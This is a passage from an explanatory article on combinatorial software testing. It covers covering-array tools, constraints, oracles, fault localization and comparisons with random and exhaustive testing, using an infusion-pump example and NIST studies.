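NIST offered testers a first version of its tool, then named FireEye, in 2008. According to NIST's *Automated Combinatorial Testing for Software* (2008), it could build arrays of strength 2 to 6. Its successor, ACTS, includes several variants of IPOG. PICT, a free program from Microsoft, is another common choice. AETG, described in the first section, builds one complete test at a time. CASA uses simulated annealing, which starts from a whole table and keeps altering it at random.

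Tools differ in speed as well as in the size of their arrays. Kuhn and colleagues mention an older tool that took 5,400 seconds to build a set of tests, while IPOG built a smaller set in 4.2 seconds. *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (2018) found that IPOG-F, a variant of IPOG in ACTS, produced smaller arrays than IPOG on average but took more than an hour on three programs that IPOG finished in under two minutes. Another variant, IPOG-D, was faster than IPOG in 4 of 14 cases with large programs but produced much larger arrays.

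For most testers, the choice of tool depends on how long each test takes. If a machine runs each test in a second, 50 extra tests don't matter, and the fastest tool is best. Spending an hour of computing to remove two tests is worthwhile if each test takes a technician half a day in a pressure chamber.

Finding the smallest possible array, and proving that it is the smallest, is much harder. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) says that exact algorithms had succeeded in very few cases. Slow search methods such as simulated annealing had produced many of the smallest known arrays, but they often needed too much time and memory for problems of practical size. Greedy methods did best on those problems.

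Exact methods had advanced by 2026, though only for small problems. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first exact algorithm, other than enumeration, for on/off parameters with forbidden pairs. They tested it at strength 2 on 300 randomly generated problems with 10 to 50 parameters, allowing 30 minutes for each.

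In 76 of the problems, the constraints ruled out any valid array. The researchers also wrote a faster method that does not guarantee the smallest array. It solved more than twice as many of the other 224 problems as either of their exact methods, and it found an array of the smallest possible size for every problem that both kinds of method solved.

The faster method's arrays were also never larger than those from ACTS, so a tester who uses ACTS may be running a few more tests than necessary. More worryingly, ACTS still produced arrays for the 76 impossible problems, so a tester with many constraints should check that the output tests obey them.

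### Combinations that cannot occur

Deleting the tests that a constraint makes impossible can leave permitted pairs untested. Suppose the tester mistakenly forbids high flow on a low battery, a rule that would hide both of the pump's faults. Test 9 is then impossible, but deleting it also removes five permitted pairs, such as high flow with a quiet alarm, that occur nowhere else in the array. Two new tests can restore all five. One has high flow, mains power, a quiet alarm and no library, and the other has low flow, a low battery, a quiet alarm and no library. The array now has ten tests, although the number of possible cases has fallen from 81 to 72.

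Constraints can also combine to forbid something that none of them forbids alone. *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (Tsuchiya, 2019) gives the example of a printer with three paper sizes (B4, A4, B5), three feeds (bypass, tray 1, tray 2) and three types of paper (thick, normal, thin). B4 paper must go through the bypass, and the bypass cannot take thick paper, so the printer cannot use thick B4 paper. A program that checked each rule separately would accept the pair of B4 and thick, and then fail to find a valid test that includes it.

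Without the rules, nine tests cover every pair of values for the printer. The rules leave only 18 of the 27 cases possible, but they raise the minimum to ten tests, the number IPOG produces. B4 paper needs two tests, one with normal and one with thin paper, and both must use the bypass. The bypass must also be tested with A4 and B5, which takes two more tests. Each of the two trays needs three tests, one for each type of paper, so the total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

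IPOG handles constraints by checking whether a partly filled test can still be completed without violating them. It does this when it lists the combinations to cover, when it chooses a value for a new parameter, and when it changes or adds a test. A complete test is easy to check, but a partial one may require a search through the ways to fill the blanks. In large models, these checks can take up most of the running time.

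Tsuchiya began working on constraint checking because industrial partners complained that a popular tool was too slow on models with many constraints. His method builds a diagram of yes-or-no questions once, before generating any tests. The diagram represents every permitted test, including partial ones, so each later check only has to follow one path through it. On 62 problems, two methods based on such diagrams were usually faster than the three other kinds of constraint checking he compared, and the one described here was the fastest.

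Adding a constraint can raise, lower or leave unchanged the minimum number of tests. In an example from Serra and colleagues, five on/off parameters need six tests to cover all pairs of values. Forbidding the fourth parameter from being on while the fifth is off leaves the minimum at six. Adding the same rule for the third parameter lowers it to five, and adding it for the second raises it to six again. Each rule removes a pair that the tests had to cover, but also makes it harder to fit the other pairs together. In their random problems, one to ten forbidden pairs generally increased the minimum, while twenty or more could raise or lower it.

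### Higher strength for some parameters

A mixed-strength array covers a chosen group of parameters at a higher strength than the rest. It saves no tests for the original pump, because covering all combinations of flow, power and library takes 27 tests, and 27 tests are already enough for strength 3 on all four parameters.

The saving appears in larger models. Suppose each parameter in the 30-parameter version of the pump has three values, and the tester wants every combination of the four that affect the motor but only pairs of the others. The four motor parameters have 81 combinations, so at least 81 tests are needed. An orthogonal array with 81 rows is enough, because it has room for 40 three-valued columns, and the tester can assign the motor parameters to four columns that together contain all 81 combinations. Strength 4 for all 30 parameters would take nearly 500 tests, judging by the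 3,749 that IPOG needed for 30 five-valued parameters.

The tester has to know which parameters interact before choosing the group. This is easy if the software's author has told the tester which four inputs the motor code reads. A tester who is guessing may use the extra tests on the wrong parameters, and a uniform array of strength 3 might then be a better use of them.

### Orders of events

For failures that depend on the order of events, testers can use a sequence covering array. Each test in the array puts the same list of events in some order, and for any t of them, every possible order appears in at least one test. The t events need not be adjacent.

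Take four things a nurse might do to the pump while it is running: unplug it, load a new drug library, change the flow, and silence the alarm. These have 24 possible orders. Any three of the events have six orders, so strength 3 needs at least six tests, and six are enough:

| Test | Done first | Next | Next | Done last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unplug | load library | change flow | silence alarm |
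| 2 | load library | unplug | silence alarm | change flow |
| 3 | silence alarm | load library | change flow | unplug |
| 4 | silence alarm | unplug | change flow | load library |
| 5 | change flow | unplug | silence alarm | load library |
| 6 | change flow | load library | silence alarm | unplug |

If the pump crashes when a nurse unplugs it, then changes the flow, and later loads a library, test 4 will trigger the crash. At strength 2, two tests are enough for any number of events, because the tester can run the events in any order in the first test and in reverse in the second.

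The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of events, for the same reason as before. Any t events have t! possible orders, so a random ordering of all the events puts them in a given order with probability 1/t!, and t! replaces v^t in the argument. For ten events at strength 3, the argument guarantees that an array of 37 tests exists, whereas running every order of the ten events would take more than 3.6 million tests.

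The insurance failure needed five steps in a fixed order, including two edits to the same birthday, so a tester building a sequence covering array for it must list the edits as separate events. Five events have 120 orders, so strength 5 needs 120 tests, but many of these are impossible because nobody can edit a record before opening it. If each event also has settings, such as which field the user edits, the tester has to combine the orders with an ordinary covering array, which multiplies the number of tests. A sequence covering array also fixes only the order of events, so it could still miss a failure like the one on Mars Pathfinder, which needed one event to fall within a brief interval.

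### Measuring tests that already exist

Many testers inherit a set of tests and cannot replace it with a covering array. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that covering arrays are sometimes impractical, but that any set of tests covers some combinations. The tester can count the combinations covered and see which are missing.

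In his slides, Kuhn works through four tests of four on/off parameters, a, b, c and d:

| Test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | on | on |

For each pair of parameters, the tester counts how many of the four combinations of values occur in the tests. The pairs b and d, and c and d, have all four. Each pair that includes a has three. Parameters b and c have only two, because they are equal in every test. The tests therefore cover 19 of 24 pairs of values, or 79%.

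Full coverage requires adding tests for the missing pairs, which are a and b both on, a and c both on, a on with d off, and the two in which b and c differ. Kuhn adds three tests, but two would be enough, one with only a and b on and one with only b off. With those two, the set has six tests, one more than the five that a covering array built from scratch would need.

A single percentage doesn't show how coverage varies among groups of parameters, so Kuhn also plots its distribution. He did this for tests of a NASA spacecraft with 82 variables, most of them on/off. The variables form 88,560 groups of three. Relatively few of these groups had less than 60% of their combinations covered, and a small number of variables accounted for the poorly covered groups. A tester can improve such a set with little effort by varying those variables more often.

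Two test sets of the same size can differ in coverage. If a tester starts from the pump's normal settings (medium flow, mains power, a quiet alarm and the current library) and changes one setting at a time, the nine tests cover 56% of the pairs, the same share as for the telephone switch, and 28 of the 108 triples (26%). The nine tests of the covering array cover all the pairs and 36 of the triples (33%). The one-at-a-time tests never combine high flow with a low battery, and this pair would appear among the missing ones.

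Coverage also appears to indicate how many faults a set of tests will find. Qin and colleagues surveyed more than ten ways to score a set of tests without looking at the code, and compared the scores with the faults detected by 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects. They concluded that one score, value combination coverage, was a valid predictor. Scores based on how evenly the tests are distributed generally took less computation.

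Before measuring coverage, the tester has to remove impossible combinations from the total, or even a perfect set of tests will score below 100%. The percentage also depends on the input model. If the model leaves out altitude, a set of tests run entirely at sea level can still score 100%.

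## Deciding whether each test passed and finding what caused a failure

A set of tests can cover every pair of values and still find nothing if nobody notices a wrong output. Suppose that in test 9 of the pump's nine-test array, which combines high flow with a low battery, the tester sets the pump to 500 millilitres per hour and it delivers 430. If the screen shows 500 and the tester checks nothing else, the test is recorded as a pass. In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. A measuring cylinder and a clock would do here, but most systems have no such simple check. In their 2010 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues called this the most glaring problem in testing, because a thousand sets of inputs are of little use to a tester who can't work out what the outputs should be.

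### Crashes and assertions

The easiest oracle to apply is checking for crashes, which requires no knowledge of what the system is for. In the 2019 slides, Kuhn and colleagues describe tests of a network simulator with 14 inputs and about 31 million configurations. They looked only for crashes and deadlocks, in which the simulated network locks up. An array of strength 2 with 28 tests found no deadlocks, one of strength 3 with 161 tests found two or three, and one of strength 4 with 752 tests found 14. More than 6% of the tests crashed the Windows version, although every input was valid. Checking for crashes would miss both of the pump's faults, because the pump keeps running while it delivers too little or ignores a dose limit.

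Programmers can also write checks, called assertions, into the code. An assertion states a condition that must hold at a given point in the program, and the program reports an error if it doesn't. The 2010 tutorial uses a cash machine as its example. For one type of account, an assertion just before the machine subtracts the money checks that the withdrawal is within the customer's limit and leaves at least the minimum balance, less the standard overdraft. The module has 11 inputs with 262,144 combinations of the chosen values, and a few hundred tests cover all combinations of values for any three or four inputs. Because the assertions check each run, nobody has to work out the right answer for each test. Kuhn and his co-authors report that assertions in smart-card software exposed 80% to 90% of errors.

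A black-box tester can't add assertions and has to rely on those the programmer wrote. An assertion also works only if the program reaches it. If an earlier fault sends the program down another path, the assertion never runs and the test appears to pass. For example, the pump might ignore dose limits because it skips the whole dose-checking routine when the library is old, and it would then skip any assertion inside that routine. An assertion could also miss the battery fault if it checks only the requested motor speed, because the software may request the correct speed from a motor that the battery is too weak to drive.

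### References, models and relations

A tester who has another system that does the same job can run both and compare the outputs. Laboratories that test network protocols do this when a company submits its own version of a protocol. The other system, called the reference, must first be tested thoroughly, and it must differ from the new system wherever the new system might be wrong. If the manufacturer's previous pump has the same motor and battery, it will also deliver 430 millilitres, and the outputs will match. If its software has the same dose-checking routine, the comparison will miss any fault in that routine too.

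Instead of using a second system, the tester can write a precise model of the rules and let a program work out the expected results. Kuhn and colleagues did this for a system that controls access to files. Users and files each have a level from 0 to 2. A user may read a file at or below their own level and write to a file at or above it. Nine tests cover every pair of values. For each test, the researchers wrote two claims, that the system will not grant access and that it will not deny it. They checked both with a model checker, a program that determines whether a claim about a model is true and produces a counterexample if it is false. One claim in each pair is false, and its counterexample gives the expected result. The system should grant access in six of the nine tests and deny it in three.

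Writing a model takes time and skill. In the tutorial's example, a $100,000 project would normally spend half its budget on testing. If a model costs $20,000 and the remaining manual tests cost $10,000, the project saves 20% overall. A model of the pump's software would expose the ignored dose limits if its writer knew the limits should apply to old libraries. If the specification doesn't mention old libraries, the writer and the programmer could easily make the same wrong assumption. The model would miss the battery fault unless it covered the delivered volume and the tester measured that volume.

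A tester who doesn't know the right output for any single test may still know how two outputs should be related. Checking such relations is called metamorphic testing. For example, the cosine of an angle should not change when the angle increases by 360 degrees, and doubling a pump's rate should double the volume it delivers in an hour. If a pump on a low battery delivers 250 millilitres at a setting of 250 and 430 at a setting of 500, the tester has found the battery fault. But a pump that delivers 10% too little at every setting satisfies the relation, so this check misses the fault. The tester might also require that raising the dose never turns a refusal into an acceptance, but a pump that accepts every dose would pass that check.

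### NIST's oracle-free method

When testers divide a range of values into classes, they assume that the system treats all values in a class alike. *Equivalence Class Verification and Oracle-free Testing Using Two-layer Covering Arrays* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to test this assumption. The tester first builds a covering array whose entries are classes. Each row becomes a small block of tests that use different values from the same classes, so all outputs in a block should match. If they differ, either the program is wrong or the tester has drawn the classes wrongly.

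Their example is a program that controls access to a building. It admits employees during working hours on weekdays, employees with administrator privileges at any time, and auditors on weekdays. The times fall into three classes (before, during and after working hours) and the days into two. An array of six rows covers every pair, and each row becomes a block of four tests, 24 in all. The researchers then planted ten faults, one at a time. One fault required the time to equal the end of the working day instead of being no later than the end. With this fault, the program applied the wrong rule at 9:00 and the right one at 17:00, so the outputs in one block differed.

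The method found eight of the ten faults. The other two replaced an "and" with an "or", which changed the answer for a whole class at once, so the outputs within the class still matched. A program that refused everybody would pass all 24 tests for the same reason.

The printed program also has an accidental fault. It gives the start of the working day as 0540, intended as 540 minutes after midnight, or 9:00. In C, a leading zero marks a number in base eight, so 0540 means 352 and the working day starts at 5:52. The researchers must have run a version with 540, because the printed one could not have produced all eight successes. All 24 tests would pass on the printed program. Triggering the fault requires an employee, a weekday and a time before 9:00, and none of the six rows has all three. An array of strength 3 would have such a row and would reveal the fault, because the outputs for midnight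 and 8:59 would differ.

Kuhn and colleagues defined classes for three of the 12 inputs to the TCAS aircraft module. They found six of the 41 planted faults with 2,280 tests and 22 with 7,760. Ordinary arrays of the same strengths need only 1,177 and 4,816 tests, but someone must supply the correct output for each. They recommend their method as a low-effort first step before conventional testing.

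For the pump, a tester could set rates of 101 and 1,000 millilitres per hour, both in the high class, and compare the fraction of each that the pump delivers. If a low battery affects only rates above 600, the fractions differ and the tester finds the fault. If it reduces every high rate by 14%, the fractions match and the tester misses it. The method also misses the fault that makes the pump ignore dose limits if it occurs with every old library.

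### Tracing a failure to a combination

Suppose the tester measures the delivered volume, and test 9 fails while the other eight pass. Test 9 has high flow, a low battery, a quiet alarm and no drug library, which form six pairs:

- high flow and low battery
- high flow and quiet alarm
- high flow and no library
- low battery and quiet alarm
- low battery and no library
- quiet alarm and no library

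If the pump always responds the same way to the same settings, a combination that occurs in a passing test can't have caused the failure. This rules out all four single values, because high flow occurs in tests 7 and 8, a low battery in tests 3 and 6, a quiet alarm in tests 2 and 4, and no library in tests 1 and 5. It rules out none of the six pairs, because each pair occurs only once in this small array. The four triples in test 9 and the full set of four values also remain, which leaves 11 of the 15 combinations as possible causes.

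The tester therefore needs more tests, and the simplest way to choose them is to change one value of the failing test at a time:

| Flow | Power | Alarm | Drug library | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | low battery | quiet | none | pass |
| high | mains | quiet | none | pass |
| high | low battery | loud | none | fail |
| high | low battery | quiet | current | fail |

The failure disappears when the flow or the power changes, but not when the alarm or the library changes. If a single combination is responsible, it is high flow with a low battery. The replacement values must not cause other failures. If the tester had chosen an old library for the last test, the pump would also have ignored its dose limits, and the two failures might have been hard to tell apart.

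The 27-test array of strength 3 would have identified this pair without extra tests. High flow and a low battery occur together in three of its tests, and all three fail. Every other pair in those tests also occurs in two passing tests, so it cannot be the cause.

### Methods that do this automatically

Systems with more inputs have far more combinations that could have caused a failure. A failing test with 20 inputs contains 4,845 combinations of four values. Kuhn and colleagues advise using an ordinary debugger when the source code is available, and recommend analysing combinations mainly for black-box testing. They also warn that when a test in an array of strength t fails, the failure may depend on more than t conditions.

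In *BayesFLo*, Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) tested a faulty version of the TCAS module with a 19-test array of strength 2, and two tests failed. Ruling out every combination in a passing test left eight pairs and 141 triples as possible causes. The real cause was one of the triples. Two earlier methods they tried put pairs before triples, so a tester using either would have investigated all eight pairs first. Ji and colleagues note that investigating each combination in critical software can cost thousands of dollars.

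The 19 tests already gave evidence for the real cause, which is the only one of the 141 triples that occurs in both failing tests. None of the eight pairs occurs in both. *BayesFLo* uses such evidence by starting each single value with a small probability of causing failures and each combination with the product of its values' probabilities. If every value starts at 1%, a given triple starts at one in a million. Seven possible sets of two pairs could also explain the two failures, each with a probability of one in 100 million, so the single triple is about 14 times as likely as all seven sets combined.

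Other methods run more tests. One is BEN, which Ghandehari, Lei and colleagues describe in *A Combinatorial Testing-Based Approach to Fault Localization*. BEN ranks the suspect combinations of input values, then puts each leading suspect into new tests in which the other values are as unsuspicious as possible. If all the new tests fail, BEN reports that combination as the cause. If it finds no cause among the pairs, it moves on to triples. The researchers tried it on 18 faulty versions of a text-search program, of which a pairwise array of 121 tests had detected only four. For those four, BEN needed 17.5 more tests on average, and a programmer with access to the source code then had to read 0.64% of it to find the fault.

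Researchers usually evaluate their own methods, which makes the results hard to compare. Friedrichs, Fögen and Lichter (2020), in *A Comparison Infrastructure for Fault Characterization Algorithms*, ran eight methods on the same systems, with up to three planted faults at a time, each triggered by two to four conditions together. The table gives the results for four of the methods, without and with constraints on the inputs.

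| Method | Reported causes that were exactly right | Real causes found | Tests run, compared with the array alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 97%, then 78% | 83%, then 50% | 1.5 times, then 1.3 |
| FIC | 73%, then 29% | 88%, then 43% | 3.4 times, then 3.6 |
| BEN | 41%, then 25% | 100%, then 62% | 1.5 times in both |
| CSP | 52%, then 49% | 46%, then 39% | no extra tests |

FIC changes one value at a time, as in the pump example. ICT builds the array one test at a time, investigates each failure immediately, and keeps any cause it finds out of later tests. CSP uses only the original results. BEN scores low in the first column partly because it often reports several larger combinations that all contain the real cause, and these count as wrong.

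Constraints made every method worse, probably because they ruled out some of the follow-up tests the methods needed. Most real systems have constraints, so the second figure in each cell is the better guide. With constraints, BEN found the largest share of the actual causes among the four methods but missed 38% of them. Even the figures with constraints may not carry over to real faults, because Friedrichs and colleagues placed their faults at random and left out any system on which at least one method did not finish.

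### When one failure hides another

A combination can be present in a test without having any effect, a problem testers call masking. Kuhn and colleagues give a small program with five on/off inputs, a to e. It returns 1 if a and b are both on. Otherwise, it returns 2 if c and d are both on and runs further checks if they are not. Suppose a programmer wrote 7 instead of 2. A test with all five inputs on includes c and d, the pair that triggers the fault, but the program returns 1 before checking them, so the test passes.

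The passing test also makes the diagnosis misleading, because it rules out the pair of c and d as the cause. Two triples remain as possible causes, both with c and d on, one with a off and the other with b off. They correctly describe when the failure occurs, but the mistake is in a line that mentions only c and d.

A failure can mask other combinations in the same way. Suppose the pump shuts down within seconds of starting test 9. The other five pairs in that test occur nowhere else in the array, so the tests have covered only 49 of the 54 pairs. The two follow-up tests above that passed together contain all five. A tester who found the cause another way and did not rerun the array after repairing the fault would leave those pairs untested.

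One failure may even hide another by making the output look right. Suppose the library's limit is 450 millilitres in an hour, and the tester sets 500 with a low battery and an old library. The pump ignores the limit, but the battery fault makes it deliver only 430. Anyone checking whether the patient received more than 450 would conclude that the limit works. Friedrichs and colleagues call this coincidental correctness, and some of the methods they list assume it never happens.

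NIST recommends measuring how many of the program's branches the tests have run, which would reveal much of this masking. If the input model is right and no branch needs more than t conditions, an array of strength t will run every branch. When some branches never run, the tester should change the input values or raise the strength. In the five-input program, the measurement would show whether any test had reached the line that should return 2. Measuring branches requires access to the code, so a black-box tester would have to ask the supplier for the measurement. Without it, a tester can at least treat any combination that occurs only in failing tests as untested. Qin and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Yilmaz, Dumlu and colleagues that uses the results of earlier tests to reduce masking.

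### Systems that do not always fail

The reasoning so far assumes that a system gives the same result every time it runs with the same settings. Many systems don't, because the result also depends on timing, temperature or chance. Suppose high flow on a low battery makes the pump deliver too little in only 10% of runs. Running test 9 once would then have a 90% chance of missing the fault, even though the array covers the pair.

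If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, the probability of not seeing it in n runs is 0.9^n. This is 5.2% after 28 runs and 4.7% after 29, so a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. For rarer failures, the number of runs needed is about three divided by the failure rate. For example, a failure that occurs in 1% of runs requires 299 runs.

Running each of the nine tests 29 times takes 261 runs. The tester could instead run all 81 possible cases three times each, which takes 243. High flow and a low battery occur together in nine of those cases, or 27 runs, which gives a 94% chance of seeing the failure. If the ignored dose limits also show up in only 10% of the runs that combine the three values involved, the 243 runs have a 61% chance of exposing them. The repeated nine-test array cannot expose them because it never combines those values. When a tester has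 to repeat a pair many times, it is usually better to vary the other settings.

Intermittent failure affects diagnosis more than detection. A single pass no longer rules out a combination, because the pair that causes the failure still passes in 90% of runs. Each of the four follow-up tests for the pump now needs 29 runs, or 116 in all. Even then, the test with the loud alarm has about a 5% chance of passing every run, which would lead the tester to conclude wrongly that the alarm matters. The test with the current library has the same chance of passing every run, so the diagnosis is wrong about 9% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes 35 runs of each test.

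*Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes choosing follow-up tests based on earlier results as unsuitable for systems that behave unpredictably. It proposes arrays that cover each combination several times, so the tester can plan all the runs in advance.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the pump fails only when its motor is hot, 29 runs on a cold morning give little more evidence than one. They also assume that harmless combinations never fail. If the pump or the measuring equipment goes wrong in 1% of runs whatever the settings, 29 runs of a harmless combination have a 25% chance of including at least one failure. The tester then has to compare how often each combination fails, which takes many more runs than waiting for a single failure.

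## How covering arrays compare with exhaustive and random tests

Instead of using a covering array, a tester could run every combination of the chosen values, if there are few enough, or pick combinations at random. Comparing an array with the full set shows whether the array missed any faults, and comparing it with the same number of random tests shows whether they would have done as well.

### Running every combination

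NIST's claim that tests of strength 4 to 6 find every fault that exhaustive tests find rests partly on a study of the Document Object Model, the standard way for programs to read and change web pages. Its Events part specifies how browsers should respond when a user clicks, types or scrolls. NIST had already tested 35 events with all 36,626 combinations of the chosen values. People had to run the tests and judge the results, so a smaller set would have saved a lot of work. In *An Application of Combinatorial Methods to Conformance Testing*, Montanez, Kuhn and colleagues (2010) built covering arrays of strength 2 to 6 for the same events.

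| Strength | Tests | Failed | Could not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 702 | 27 | 473 |
| 3 | 1,342 | 27 | 529 |
| 4 | 1,818 | 72 | 1,309 |
| 5 | 2,742 | 72 | 1,762 |
| 6 | 4,227 | 72 | 2,352 |
| All combinations | 36,626 | 72 | about half |

The strength-4 covering array produced the same 72 failures as the exhaustive set, using 5% as many tests. Montanez and colleagues concluded that exhaustive testing added no benefit and that no fault needed more than four conditions to trigger it.

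The reduction in tests came from nine events, such as clicks and mouse movements, that have 14 or 15 parameters each. For these events, 776 strength-4 tests replaced 35,584 exhaustive ones. The other 26 events have so few combinations that the strength-4 set includes all 1,042 of them. The strength-4 set could therefore have missed faults only in the nine large events.

The failure counts suggest that those nine events had no faults for the smaller test sets to miss. A fault that needs four particular on/off settings makes about one test in 16 fail, which would be 272 of the 4,352 exhaustive tests for a mouse click but only about five of the 86 tests in the array. The number of failing tests should then rise steeply between strength 4 and the full set, but it stayed at exactly 72. Most likely, all 72 failures came from the small events, which every set from strength 4 upwards tested completely.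 This reasoning assumes that the researchers counted failing tests rather than distinct faults. They appear to have done so, because at each strength the failures, the passes and the tests that could not run add up to the number of tests.

Many tests could not run, almost always because the browser did not support the feature. This affected 72% of the strength-4 tests. Montanez, Kuhn and colleagues (2012) report in *Evaluation of Fault Detection Effectiveness for Combinatorial and Exhaustive Selection* that about 48% of the full set ran. The arrays therefore covered fewer combinations than their strength implies.

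The TCAS aircraft module makes a better experiment because its faults were planted, so the researchers knew what there was to find. In *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, Kuhn and Okun chose values for the module's 12 inputs that gave 230,400 combinations, and used a model of the module to work out the correct outputs. Of the 41 faulty versions, two pairs were equivalent and one version contained an error with no effect, which left 38 faults. Kuhn and Okun did not report running all 230,400 combinations, so this comparison uses the known faults in place of exhaustive results.

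| Strength | Tests | Faults these tests found | Faults found, including by weaker sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 156 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 461 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 1,450 | 34 | 34 |
| 5 | 4,309 | 36 | 38 |
| 6 | 11,094 | 37 | 38 |

The 100% usually quoted for strength 5 comes from the last column. On their own, the strength-5 tests missed two faults that weaker sets had caught by luck, and the strength-6 tests missed one. But tests that contain every combination of six values cannot miss a fault that needs six conditions or fewer. So unless the sets lacked some combinations they were built to contain, at least two of the planted faults needed more than five conditions, and at least one needed more than six, which is more than any failure in NIST's records. This contradicts the usual reading that five conditions were enough for every TCAS fault.

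The results for this module still give a tester some reason for confidence. The strength-4 tests found 34 of the 38 faults using about 0.6% of the possible combinations, and the strength-6 tests found 37 using about 5%.

The network simulator described earlier had too many configurations to run them all, so Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation*, compared covering arrays with random sets of the same size. They counted the configurations that deadlocked and repeated each comparison for five simulation lengths.

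| Strength | Tests | Deadlocks found by the array | Deadlocks found by random tests, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 161 | 2 or 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 11.7 |

Random tests did slightly better than the array at strength 2, and the array did better at strength 4. Kuhn and colleagues reported both differences as statistically significant, but they counted the five simulation lengths as separate evidence even though they ran the same array each time. At strength 4, the array deadlocked 14 times at every length. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Random sets that average 0.6 deadlocks have none more than half the time, and sets that average 11.7 have 14 or more about 30% of the time. Both methods found deadlocks in this program at about the same rate, somewhat under 2% of tests.

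### Nine random tests on the pump

Each of the infusion pump's parameters has three values, so a random test contains a given pair of values with probability 1/9. Nine random tests all miss the pair with probability (8/9)^9, or 35%. The table gives the chance that nine tests contain a given combination, assuming that the tester assigns the array's values at random.

| Combination | Nine-test array | Nine random tests |
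|---|---|---|
| A given pair of values | 100% | 65% |
| A given triple of values | 33% | 29% |
| One exact setting of all four parameters | 11% | 11% |

The array is much better than random tests at catching fault A, which needs two conditions, but barely better at catching fault B, which needs three. Its slight advantage on fault B comes from never repeating a combination of three values.

A tester can make up the difference by running more random tests. It takes 26 random tests to have a 95% chance of including a given pair, and about 60 to have a 95% chance of including all 54. Running the 51 extra tests may be easier than building an array if each test takes a second, but the array is clearly better if each takes half a day.

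For larger systems, the comparison depends mostly on the array's size relative to v^t, the number of combinations of values for any t parameters. N random tests contain a given combination with probability of about 1 − e^(−N/v^t). If an array has v^t tests, as the pump's does, the same number of random tests will contain a given combination about 63% of the time (slightly more for a system as small as the pump). If the array has twice as many tests, the figure is 86%, and with three times as many it is 95%.

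Kuhn and colleagues measured this with covering arrays generated by IPOG. The percentages below show what share of the combinations appeared in random test sets of the same size.

| Parameters | Values each | Tests at strength 2 | Pairs in as many random tests | Tests at strength 4 | 4-way combinations in as many random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 94.1% | 42 | 93.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 172 | 82.1% | 29,231 | 94.6% |
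| 20 | 2 | 12 | 96.5% | 66 | 98.6% |
| 20 | 10 | 215 | 88.4% | 48,374 | 99.2% |
| 25 | 10 | 229 | 90.0% | 54,856 | 99.6% |

Random testing does better relative to covering arrays as parameters are added. The array needs more tests to fit the new columns, so a random set of the same size also gets more tests, but any two parameters still have the same number of value pairs to cover. Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand proved in 2012 that, without constraints, random testing approaches the effectiveness of covering arrays as the number of parameters increases. Giving each parameter more values makes random testing worse at strength 2, because the array gets closer to its minimum size, but makes little difference at strength 4.

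A tool that builds needlessly large arrays also makes random testing look better, because the random set used for comparison is larger too. The larger array may itself find more faults, since its extra tests cover more higher-strength combinations. Kuhn and colleagues therefore warned that the smallest array is not always the best for testing. They suggested using random values to fill any blanks the algorithm leaves, which adds more of these combinations than filling every blank with the same value.

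Random testing needs many extra tests to cover the last combinations. For the device with 20 ten-valued inputs, 48,374 random tests contain 99.2% of the 4-way combinations but miss nearly 400,000. Across 20 problem sizes, random sets had to be on average 3.9 times as large as the covering array to contain every pair, and 3.2 times as large to contain every 4-way combination.

### How constraints change the comparison

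Constraints can make a permitted combination rare among random tests. Of the 18 permitted settings of the printer in the earlier example, only one uses thin B4 paper, while three use A4 paper from tray 1. Ten random tests that obey the rules have a 44% chance of including the first combination and an 84% chance of including the second. The ten-test array includes both combinations.

The gap has no upper limit, as Arcuri and Briand also pointed out. Suppose a program has 20 on/off options and a diagnostic mode that forces all 20 off. There are 1,048,576 permitted configurations with the diagnostic mode off and one with it on. A configuration chosen uniformly at random would almost never have the mode on, but even a covering array of strength 1 has to include one that does. A tester can avoid this problem with random tests by first choosing at random whether the mode is on and then filling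 in the other options, but this requires knowing which options are so restrictive.

### The dispute over pairwise testing

Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004) presented the strongest experimental challenge to covering arrays in *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*. They planted faults in software, compared arrays from a common greedy algorithm with random test sets, and found no significant difference in the faults detected. The random sets contained nearly as many combinations as the arrays did.

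The arithmetic predicts this for most programs of any size. The earlier program has 100 faults, of which 60 need one condition, 25 need two, 10 need three and 5 need four. If it has 20 inputs with ten values each, a pairwise array of 215 tests would find all 85 faults that need one or two conditions, and about two of the others by chance. The same number of random tests would find all 60 one-condition faults, about 22 of the two-condition faults and about two of the others. The totals are about 87 and 84, and an experiment would need a great many planted faults to detect a difference that small.

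Kuhn and colleagues replied that covering 99% of the combinations may not be adequate in practice, and that reaching 100% with random tests takes several times as many tests. Their argument is strong when a single missed fault would be very serious, as in a pump, or when each test is slow. It is weaker for a program with many parameters and quick tests, because the tester can run more random ones. Schroeder and his co-authors did not expect their result to hold in every situation, and thought it would lead to better arrays.

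James Bach and Patrick Schroeder made a broader case the same year in a paper that called pairwise testing "a best practice that isn't". They argued that its success depends on things the array does not provide, such as well-chosen values and a reliable way to judge the output. They also objected that it gives too little attention to the combinations people use most. None of the nine tests in the pump's array uses the normal settings, so the array would miss a fault that occurred only with those settings, even though patients would meet that failure most often.

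The tester can easily fix this last problem by making the normal settings the first test and letting the tool build the rest of the array around it. The points about values and oracles are correct, but they apply equally to random tests, which use the same values and need the same judgements.

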